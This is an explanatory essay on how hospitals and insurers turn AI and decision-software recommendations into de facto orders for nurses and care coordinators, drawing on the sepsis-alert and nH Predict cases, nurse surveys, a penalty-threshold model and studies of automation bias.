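# How organisations use AI recommendations to overrule their own experts

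## When software and a professional disagree

Many organisations give their trained staff software that recommends what to do in a particular case. Hospitals use it to warn of infection, police forces to match a face to a name, and employers to sort job applicants. The nurse, officer or recruiter usually keeps the right to decide. But the organisation can make it hard for them to disagree with the software, through rules, targets, sanctions or extra work, and with enough of this pressure a recommendation works much like an order. Even without such pressure, people accept a machine's output too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

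The professionals in this section are front-line experts, who deal with the case directly. They override the software when they depart from its recommendation and defer to it when they follow the recommendation, whatever their reason for following it.

### A sepsis alert in Nevada

By 2026 Adam Hart had been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of his dispute over a computer alert, which it dates to a few years earlier.

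Hart was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure due to infection, and early treatment is critical, so the hospital had a fixed list of steps for staff to take after a flag. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift's nurses, told Hart to get the woman into a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

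Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that her body might not cope with a rapid infusion and that the fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson later declined to comment on the case, but said the hospital regards AI as one of many tools and that it "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

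In an earlier account, an Associated Press story from March 2025, the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids. The story appeared as IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* and, slightly shortened, as Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*. It doesn't mention dopamine, but a patient can receive both, so the two accounts may be compatible. Other details are missing from the public record. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms and near-harms from AI, lists the software's developer as unknown and uses the magazine's publication date because no source gives the date of the event.

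It is also unclear whether Hart was right about the fluids. *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, a 2025 review, reports that no prospective study has examined the question in dialysis patients, and that in several retrospective studies patients fared about the same on generous and restricted fluids. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians often withhold the full dose from patients with kidney failure, although many studies find no more complications among those who receive it. These comparisons could hide a real danger if doctors gave less fluid to the patients they thought most at risk.

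The alert may well have been correct. *Sepsis in hemodialysis patients* (Abou Dagher, Harmouche and colleagues, 2015) reviewed past cases of 90 dialysis patients with sepsis or a bloodstream infection at one hospital and found that dialysis catheters were the most common source of infection in the blood. The catheter that made Hart doubt the treatment was therefore also a reason to suspect sepsis. Hart objected to the fluids, which both accounts attribute to the protocol. As far as anyone has reported, the software only warned of sepsis.

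### The parties

That detail matters because different people write the software and the protocol. The vendor builds and sells the software. Nobody has named the vendor in Hart's case, but Epic, which makes electronic health records, is a leading one in American hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

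Hospital managers buy the program, decide when it should raise an alert and write the protocol staff must then follow, but they are seldom present when a professional disagrees with it. In Henderson the charge nurse spoke for them, and because she was also a health professional, the dispute looked like one between colleagues. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real ones, who spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the program that sets her shifts. Wells and Park also find that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool errs.

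In this case, Hart is the front-line expert and the woman with the catheter is the person affected. Neither account includes her view of her treatment.

Managers have serious reasons for wanting a protocol. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international guideline on sepsis (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), cites a randomised trial with 60,055 patients in which hospital units switched to electronic alerts at staggered dates. The risk of death in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alerts. Staff also received training and feedback, so the trial does not show that the software alone caused the reduction. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the clinicians who go to a patient whose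 condition suddenly worsens. Fewer inpatients died after the hospital introduced the alert, but a study of this kind shows only an association and cannot establish the cause.

In that second arrangement, the software alerts staff, who then look at the patient. The Nevada protocol went from an alert to a treatment, and the evidence for that step is weaker. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's guideline summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight (about two litres for a 70-kilogram person) in the first three hours for patients with septic shock or poor blood flow from sepsis. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low and told clinicians to consider the individual patient. The recommendation is conditional, and Prescott and colleagues add that conditional recommendations are less likely to suit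 "rigid performance metrics or enforcement".

### What the software produces

A clinical decision support system is software whose output informs decisions about a patient's care. The output can take several forms, and the expert has something different to check in each.

The simplest output is a score. Epic's second sepsis model turns 66 features of a patient's record into a number from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. A higher number means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Staff see an alert when the score crosses a threshold set by the hospital. The alert carries less information than the score, since a patient just over the threshold and a patient far above it can trigger the same alert.

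A ranking puts cases in order, such as patients waiting in an emergency department or applicants for a job. It does not show whether the first case is urgent or the last is safe to ignore. Generated advice is text, typically from a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of writing. A hospital may use one to summarise a patient's chart or draft an order. A single paragraph of generated advice can contain a dozen statements, and a nurse who doubts it has to check each one separately.

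Some alerts come from older tools that are not AI in the current sense, because experts set their criteria and point values in advance. Wells and Park exclude these tools from their inventory and count only systems that learn patterns from data. Nobody has reported which type flagged Hart's patient, but it would have made little difference to the bedside dispute, because the protocol called for the same steps either way.

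All these programs depend on data that someone has entered or a sensor has measured. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models mostly analyse medical records, which omit things that nurses and doctors notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Anyone who examines the patient can see a catheter below the collarbone. It is unclear from either account whether the catheter was recorded in the hospital's system when the flag appeared.

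### Cut-offs, false alarms and missed cases

The cut-off is the score at which the software issues an alert. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not have the condition, and a missed case is a patient who has it but gets no alert in time. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed cases but increases false alarms.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measure the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They examined 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals while Epic's second model was calculating scores without showing them to staff. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the stays. With a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, the model would have flagged 650 of these in advance and missed 399. About 12% of the roughly 30,900 stays without sepsis would also have reached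 the cut-off at some point. That is some 3,800 false alarms, so only about one flagged stay in seven involved sepsis.

The model could separate sick from healthy patients fairly well and still produce this result, because sepsis was rare. Even with a small error rate, the false alerts among 30,900 people without sepsis outnumbered the correct alerts among the 1,049 who had it. When the researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to how staff see them, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

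Among patients without sepsis, nearly a third of those over 69 would have triggered an alert, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those under 34. Hart's patient was elderly. If the program in Henderson behaved like Epic's, which nobody can confirm, it would often have flagged patients her age who didn't have sepsis. In that case, an alert was a good reason to examine her but not, on its own, to start a treatment that might harm her.

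False alarms take up staff time even when nobody wrongly acts on them. In Scientific American, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams.

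No cut-off is correct for every hospital. Wong and colleagues studied the same model across 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems and calculated the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 30 would have raised an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Between 13% and 26% of the patients above these cut-offs had sepsis. The choice of cut-off depends on how many false alarms a hospital will accept to avoid a missed case, and managers usually decide that before any particular patient arrives.

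### Authority, skill and the power to make others comply

Formal authority is a person's right to decide, given by a law, a licence or a job description. For sepsis fluids, the rules of a federal quality measure show who holds it. The Quality Reporting Center (2015), which answers hospitals' questions about the measure, wrote that it "is not a mandate for care" and that physicians should use their best judgement, although the measure made no exception for kidney failure. From January 2022, the measure accepted a smaller dose with a documented reason, according to ACDIS's *SEP-1 adapts to volume concerns*. The Quality Reporting Center's training slides, *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), list renal failure among the acceptable reasons. The order and the reason must come from a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant. An ordinary staff nurse can see the catheter,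 object and refuse, but needs one of them to sign for a change in dose.

Demonstrated skill is how often a person's judgement proves right, especially when it differs from the software's. Cases where they agree reveal little, because following either would have led to the same decision. Hart's long experience was a reasonable ground for listening to him, but nobody has published a count of how often his disagreements with the system turned out well. The physician's order ended the argument because a physician may give such orders, but it does not prove Hart's skill. If the woman was in septic shock, dopamine was arguably the second-best drug, because the 2026 guideline, published after the event, recommends norepinephrine ahead of it with high certainty.

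Hospitals can measure skill when they choose to. For about a year, UC Davis Health in California tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs and sends alerts, alongside its existing monitors. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said more cautiously that the alerts offered no clear advantage over current monitoring, and it dropped the device.

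Software also has a track record, sometimes a good one. In the study by Wong and colleagues, correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests that suggested they suspected sepsis. But a track record applies only to the version of the program that was tested. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research in which Epic's first model caught only 33% of cases and 12% of its alerts were right.

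The power to make others comply can exist without either of these. The charge nurse's instruction carried weight because rank and a protocol backed it, and it would have carried the same weight if the alert had been false. Hart could resist only by refusing outright. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations, Euronews reported. Its demands include protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice.

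### The same conflict in other work

Facial recognition software may identify a suspect when the investigating officer, who has seen the evidence, believes it is the wrong person. A screening program may rank a job applicant too low for an interview when a recruiter who has read the application would like to meet them. A program that predicts wear on aircraft parts may schedule a replacement for next month when the engineer who has just inspected the part wants the aircraft grounded tonight.

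All of these settings raise two questions. Does the practice concentrate control among the people who choose and configure the software while spreading the blame for mistakes among everyone else? And which laws, inspection rules and working procedures can help organisations defer to experts or software according to what each does well?

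## How an organisation turns a recommendation into an order

### What counts as institutional pressure

Rules, targets, sanctions and extra work become institutional pressure when they leave the expert worse off for overriding a recommendation than for following it. If a hospital requires a note only from nurses who disregard a sepsis alert, it pushes them towards following the software, even if the note takes two minutes. Requiring a note on every alert, whatever the nurse decides, adds work without creating that pressure.

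Ordinary supervision does not favour compliance the way pressure to follow the software does. A good supervisor judges a decision by whether it was sound, and would be as unhappy with a nurse who carried out an obviously harmful instruction as with one who ignored an obviously sick patient. Clinical guidelines describe what usually works and leave room for unusual patients. A clinician who departs from one may have to give a reason, but a good reason is enough. Persuasion aims to change what the expert believes. A vendor who shows a nurse that most of the alerts she disputed last year were correct gives her grounds to doubt herself. Pressure can stop her from acting on her judgment even if she remains just as sure that the software is wrong.

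A hospital can turn a guideline from advice into pressure without changing its wording. Managers only have to start counting how often each clinician departs from it and treat a high count as a fault. Making overrides difficult may still protect patients where the software is right more often than the staff who disagree with it.

### Protocols and second signatures

The most direct way is a protocol that requires staff to take a set action after an alert, as in Adam Hart's emergency department. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises another case, which Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who worked with the BioButton sensor, described to the Wall Street Journal. An alert flagged one of her cancer patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the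 protocol after a flag unless a physician approved otherwise, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

UC Davis, by contrast, told the newspaper that algorithms are a starting point for assessment and that it recommends steps such as the blood test but does not require them. It said nurses who feel strongly that a step makes no sense for their patient should use their judgement and contact the physician. The hospital said it does not discipline nurses for overriding a recommendation "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care".

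The two accounts conflict on whether the protocol was compulsory, and we can't tell which is right without the written rule. Both say that nurses can draw the blood if they accept the alert but have to contact a physician if they doubt it. This is the second mechanism, in which staff need another person's sign-off only when they disagree with the recommendation. A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a version of this by requiring a supervisor's approval for some overrides.

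Requiring a second signature is useful because another trained person reviews the case before anyone sets a warning aside. But a physician who must approve a nurse's overrides, for example, sees only the alerts the nurse rejects, and won't catch the ones she wrongly obeys. Overriding an alert also takes the nurse more effort, even if the physician always approves, because she has to find a busy doctor and argue her case.

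Beebe's case is weaker evidence against the protocol than it first appears. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, so an overlooked infection can quickly become dangerous, while a blood test is a small intervention. A negative result does not show that skipping the test would have been wise. Her complaint is more convincing as a description of her position. She told the newspaper that she could not know why the algorithm had flagged the patient, and that she felt "moral distress" at being unable to do what she thought right.

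### A prediction that became a target

The best-documented case of pressure through numbers comes from health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Many members need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital, and the plan pays only while they meet Medicare's criteria. The company naviHealth manages this care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

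naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients, and estimates how many days the patient will need. In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe what the company did with these estimates. The front-line experts in their account are naviHealth's care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who speak with patients and nursing homes and run the software. A coordinator can press for a longer stay or refer the case to one of the company's physicians, who may end payment. Several former employees found the predictions useful. They objected to how managers applied them.

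In 2022, according to the documents, naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had estimated. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The company calculated the figure across all of a coordinator's patients, so ten patients with a combined estimate of 100 days could stay 101 days between them. The target therefore didn't specify which patient's stay had to end.

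The 1% allowance was small. One coordinator whom Ross and Herman visited had 27 patients, and the software gave one of them 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days and the allowance between four and five days. One patient needing an extra week would put the coordinator over it unless others left early. The 2023 document also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a relapse may have helped a coordinator meet the target.

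A coordinator who made no mistakes could still miss the target by chance. Suppose that the predictions are right on average and that individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, an invented figure but a modest one for patients recovering from strokes and broken hips. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days, or 9%. Even if every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, the coordinator would overshoot a 1% margin nearly half the time. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only", which is a fair description of the software but hard to reconcile with such a narrow target.

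### Records, workload and discipline

To enforce a target, an organisation has to record how staff perform against it. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth managers logged and audited coordinators' conversations about discharge, and that one internal presentation showed month by month how staff had performed against the 1% figure. The company also tracked how many of each coordinator's patients appealed against the end of their coverage. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked there, recalled a supervisor telling her that her appeals were high and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing.

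None of this was a direct count of overrides, though days beyond the estimate come close. An organisation that logs overrides can go further and rank its staff by them. The log itself is harmless and even necessary, because without it nobody could learn whose disagreements with the software tend to prove right. Managers put pressure on staff when they use the log to compare how often people disagree but never check who was correct.

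Managers can have a similar effect by leaving staff too little time, without telling them how to treat the software. The coordinator with 27 patients had recently had 40. nH Predict produced its estimate within minutes, but showing the estimate was too short for a particular patient meant collecting records and speaking with the nursing home and the family. The coordinator told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to do all this properly for everyone.

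The physicians above them may have been short of time too. In 2021 coordinators complained that a physician kept cutting off patients they had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read the whole file. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, makes the more extreme allegation that the company's doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. At that speed, a doctor's signature would add nothing to the software's output. Cigna is contesting the case.

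The threat of discipline makes the other mechanisms harder to resist. Former naviHealth employees said that when coordinators repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date, managers asked whether they needed retraining. Lynch said the company put her on a performance plan and fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal can't be attributed to the length-of-stay target alone. But the two pressures can combine, because coordinators who spend time contesting estimates have less time for other paperwork. Concern about this kind of discipline has led some legislators to propose bills against retaliation.

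### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the software to refuse care or rewards employees for doing so. It told STAT that physicians make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but described it as one of several measures, based on company-wide data. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into why a coordinator missed the target and would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

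In a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help set case review dates, though they remain responsible for the schedule. Coordinators may approve further care, but only a physician may deny it, after an individual review and without relying on the software. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 such physicians.

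On paper, the second signature at naviHealth protects the patient, because a coordinator needs one to end payment but not to continue it. The reported target worked against this protection, because every extra day a coordinator approved counted against her and a referral to a physician didn't. UnitedHealth's answer and the internal documents could both be accurate, since the answer is about who signs the denial and the documents are about the staff who decide which cases reach that person and with what recommendation.

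Even the written rule was different for some patients. Ross and Herman obtained instructions that barred coordinators from approving nursing home admission requests for certain groups, including most people who already lived permanently in such homes. Coordinators had to send these requests to a physician, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth rejected that description and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. It lifted the restrictions in November 2023 after what it called a standard review.

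### The Senate inquiry and the Lokken lawsuit

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS handled requests for care after a hospital stay. According to an account of it on file with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of such requests in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, and its refusal rate for nursing homes rose ninefold. The increase coincided with the use of nH Predict.

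These figures are a poor test of the 1% target. They count requests for permission before care begins, whereas the target applied to patients already in a nursing home. They also cover rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the software. naviHealth took over the management of this care in July 2019, and new managers or stricter criteria could have raised refusals even without an algorithm. The senators have continued their inquiry. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, announces further demands for records from the three insurers, following reports by the health department's inspector general.

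The lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in November 2023. Lokken was a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter, a critic of the industry, recounts that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until his death. The complaint is the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and by the complaint's count only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 9,980.

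In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law displaces them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. Both depend on a promise in the company's insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide on members' care. The court will mainly consider whether the company kept that promise, and will not decide whether each patient deserved more days of care.

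The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to produce records that bear directly on institutional pressure. They cover the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and physicians who make recommendations on this care, and go back to November 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after nH Predict arrived. The court rejected the company's argument that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. It did not make UnitedHealth disclose the source code. If the records enter the public court file, they could settle many claims that now rest on the accounts of a few former employees.

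No court has yet ruled on whether the software took the place of physicians. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek the court's permission to represent all affected members. The exchange of factual evidence closes in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine is relevant because the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the request came more than a year after the deadline.

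### What nurses report in surveys

Court cases and interviews cannot show how common such pressure is, but surveys might. The survey with the most relevant questions comes from National Nurses United, the union that campaigns for a right to override. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% of the 1,042 registered nurses surveyed said AI had led them to decisions that, in their own professional view, went against patients' interests. The question covered both patient care and staffing.

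Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the software, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The last two groups add up to roughly 160 people, or 16% of everyone in the sample. The 31% is a share of this subgroup, not of all the nurses surveyed. About 7% of those who answered had both met a recommendation they thought bad for patients and believed they had no right to depart from it.

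*AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, an opinion article by Nogueira and Gleason, researchers at the Johns Hopkins School of Nursing, cites two larger surveys. In one, the country's largest nurses' union questioned 2,300 nurses, and 69% of those who work where AI heavily directs care said that the algorithm routinely contradicts what they know is right. In the other, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 7,200 nurses and found that 61% could not trust what AI suggests. The article paraphrases the answers without quoting the questions, and the wording could matter a lot, because a nurse who ticks "accuracy" on a list of concerns has said much less than that she cannot trust the software.

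A union survey is good evidence that a practice exists and of how nurses understand their workplace rules. That understanding matters because a nurse who believes she may not override a recommendation will act accordingly. The survey is much weaker evidence of how common the practice is, because nurses with a grievance are more likely to respond and the union has an interest in the result. It also can't show whether the nurses were right about their patients or their hospitals' rules. UC Davis would presumably dispute Beebe's answer to the question about overrides.

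### How sure an expert must be

Requiring a signature, setting a target and threatening dismissal all change the override threshold, which is how sure an expert must be that the software is wrong before overriding it. A short calculation gives the threshold's value.

Let q be the probability, in the expert's own judgement, that the software is wrong. Let F be the penalty the expert personally suffers for a wrong override, and G the penalty for wrong compliance. Assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing and that the expert wants only to keep the expected penalty low. An override is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected penalty is (1 − q)F. Compliance is wrong with probability q, so its expected penalty is qG. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

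(1 − q)F < qG.

Adding qF to both sides gives F < q(F + G), so the expert overrides only if

q > F/(F + G).

An expert may face a penalty F for wrongly overriding the software and a penalty G for wrongly following it. To minimise the expected penalty, the expert overrides only when the probability that the software is wrong exceeds a threshold. If the penalties are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the expert does whatever seems more likely to be right. If F is nine times G, the threshold is 0.9. An expert who is 85% sure that the software is wrong then expects a penalty of 1.35G (0.15 × 9G) for overriding and 0.85G for complying, and so complies.

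The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. An organisation with mild sanctions can still distort decisions if nearly all of them fall on overrides. Experts respond to the penalties they expect. If UC Davis described its policy correctly, F was small for any reasonable override, but Beebe believed she risked discipline and acted on that belief. Nurses who haven't heard of a lenient policy, or don't trust it, will act as if the policy were strict.

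Expected penalties can be lopsided even when the written sanctions are equal. Suppose a hospital gives the same reprimand for both kinds of mistake, but notices 90% of wrong overrides and 10% of wrong compliance. This is plausible because an override is recorded under one person's name, while someone who follows the protocol does the same as everyone else. The expected penalty for a wrong override is then nine times that for wrong compliance, and the threshold is again 0.9.

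Extra work changes the formula differently, because the expert has to do it whether the override is right or wrong. If every override takes an amount c of time and trouble, the condition becomes q > (F + c)/(F + G). With F and G equal and c half as large as either, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Once c is as large as G, the threshold reaches 1, and even an expert who is certain that the software is wrong gains nothing personally by overriding it. The naviHealth target, as former employees describe it, also added to c, because extra days counted against a coordinator even when the patient qualified for them under Medicare's rules.

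Real experts also care about their patients, which is why some refuse to comply whatever the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 9 for a wrong override (F) and 1 for wrong compliance (G), and that the expert minds harm to the patient as much as a penalty of 10, whichever mistake causes it. The totals are then 19 for a wrong override and 11 for wrong compliance, and the threshold for overriding falls from 0.9 to 19/30, or about 0.63. The expert who is 85% sure now overrides. Organisations that pressure their staff this way therefore depend on those same people's consciences to prevent the worst results.

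### The threshold that would serve the patient

The same reasoning gives the threshold that would be best for the patient. Let L be the harm to the patient of a wrong override and B the harm of wrong compliance. Overriding does less expected harm when

q > L/(L + B).

If wrongly overriding the software would do as much harm as wrongly following it, the expert should override whenever the software is more likely wrong than right. If pressure from the organisation makes an expert override only when at least 90% sure that the software is wrong, the expert will comply when 50% to 90% sure, even though overriding would be better for the patient. This assumes that the expert's confidence is justified. An expert who feels 85% sure but is right only half the time needs a higher threshold or better training.

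The patient's threshold for overriding an alert is sometimes high. In Beebe's case, wrongly overriding the alert would have meant missing sepsis in a man with leukaemia, while wrongly following it meant an unnecessary blood test. If the first harm is 20 times the second, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. A nurse who was 90% sure that the alert was false should still have drawn the blood, and a rule that pushed her to do so served the patient. In Hart's case, the fluids themselves might have harmed a woman whose kidneys were failing. The two harms were closer in size, so less certainty was enough to justify a refusal.

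For a patient in a nursing home, the threshold may be very low. If a coordinator wrongly extends a stay, the patient spends some unneeded days in an institution, with some risk of infection, but if she wrongly accepts the predicted date, a person who cannot yet manage stairs or use the bathroom alone may go home and fall. If the second harm were four times the first, the threshold would be 0.2, and the coordinator should press for more time whenever she saw more than a one-in-five chance that the estimate was too short. Insurers can fairly reply that someone pays for the extra days, and that nursing homes used to keep patients longer than necessary because it was profitable. Counting that cost raises L and so raises the threshold, but the cost would have to be 35 times the harm of the unneeded days to bring the threshold up to 0.9.

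The expert's threshold matches the patient's when F/G equals L/B, meaning that the penalties for the two mistakes are in the same proportion as the harms. No single penalty ratio can match the harms for every alert. If a hospital punished wrong overrides 20 times as heavily as wrong compliance, its nurses would make sensible decisions about blood tests but dangerous ones about fluids.

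## Deference that nobody ordered

The override threshold matters only to experts who suspect that the software is wrong, and many never do. In experiments without targets, logs or sanctions, doctors still give up correct answers for a machine's wrong ones. If a hospital dropped all its penalties for overriding the software, its doctors would probably still defer to it often.

### Wrong advice, freely taken

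Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among users of clinical software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review of AI in psychological practice, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. An error of omission can occur without any recommendation to override, as when a nurse skips a check because no alert appeared.

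The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

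Those readers saw only a category for each image, whereas a language model's answer can also come with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 points for the single most likely diagnosis.

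These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that advice gave them. The trial had no group working without advice, so it cannot show how much worse doctors did with bad advice than they would have done alone.

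In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, in 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the correct answer.

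The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians who thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 among those who saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign perceived support at random, so doctors already persuaded by CORA may have read its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues argue that their physicians were discriminating, since pure automation bias would mean hardly ever resisting bad advice. That is a demanding standard for a bias, and losing a third of one's correct answers to wrong suggestions is serious even if it doesn't meet it.

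### A voice that sounds objective

People yield partly because they think the machine is better informed and less partial than they are. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, looked for this in moral judgement, where one might expect people to trust themselves. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a participant hears a group agree on a wrong answer before giving their own. The participants, 165 members of the public in Russia, considered 18 dilemmas in which one person can be sacrificed to save several. On 12 of these, the other answers went against the usual moral view.

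Some participants heard those answers from six actors on a video call. Others heard them from recordings in a synthetic voice, which they believed was an AI. The AI either gave only an answer or added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group heard no answers. The AI that gave reasons swayed people 0.8 standard deviations more than the one that didn't, and about as much as the human group did. With some 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the human group and the AI that gave reasons. The measure is also confusing, because the paper derives its reference answers from the control group but treats closeness to them as a sign of conformity.

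In the same experiment, participants answered aloud and then filled in a form of their own. Their spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time in the human group, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. People who went along with the group often kept their own opinion, while those who went along with the AI that gave reasons mostly seem to have changed their minds. One participant who had heard the AI that gave no reasons explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." An employer that punishes staff for overriding the software puts some of the same pressure on them as a crowd would.

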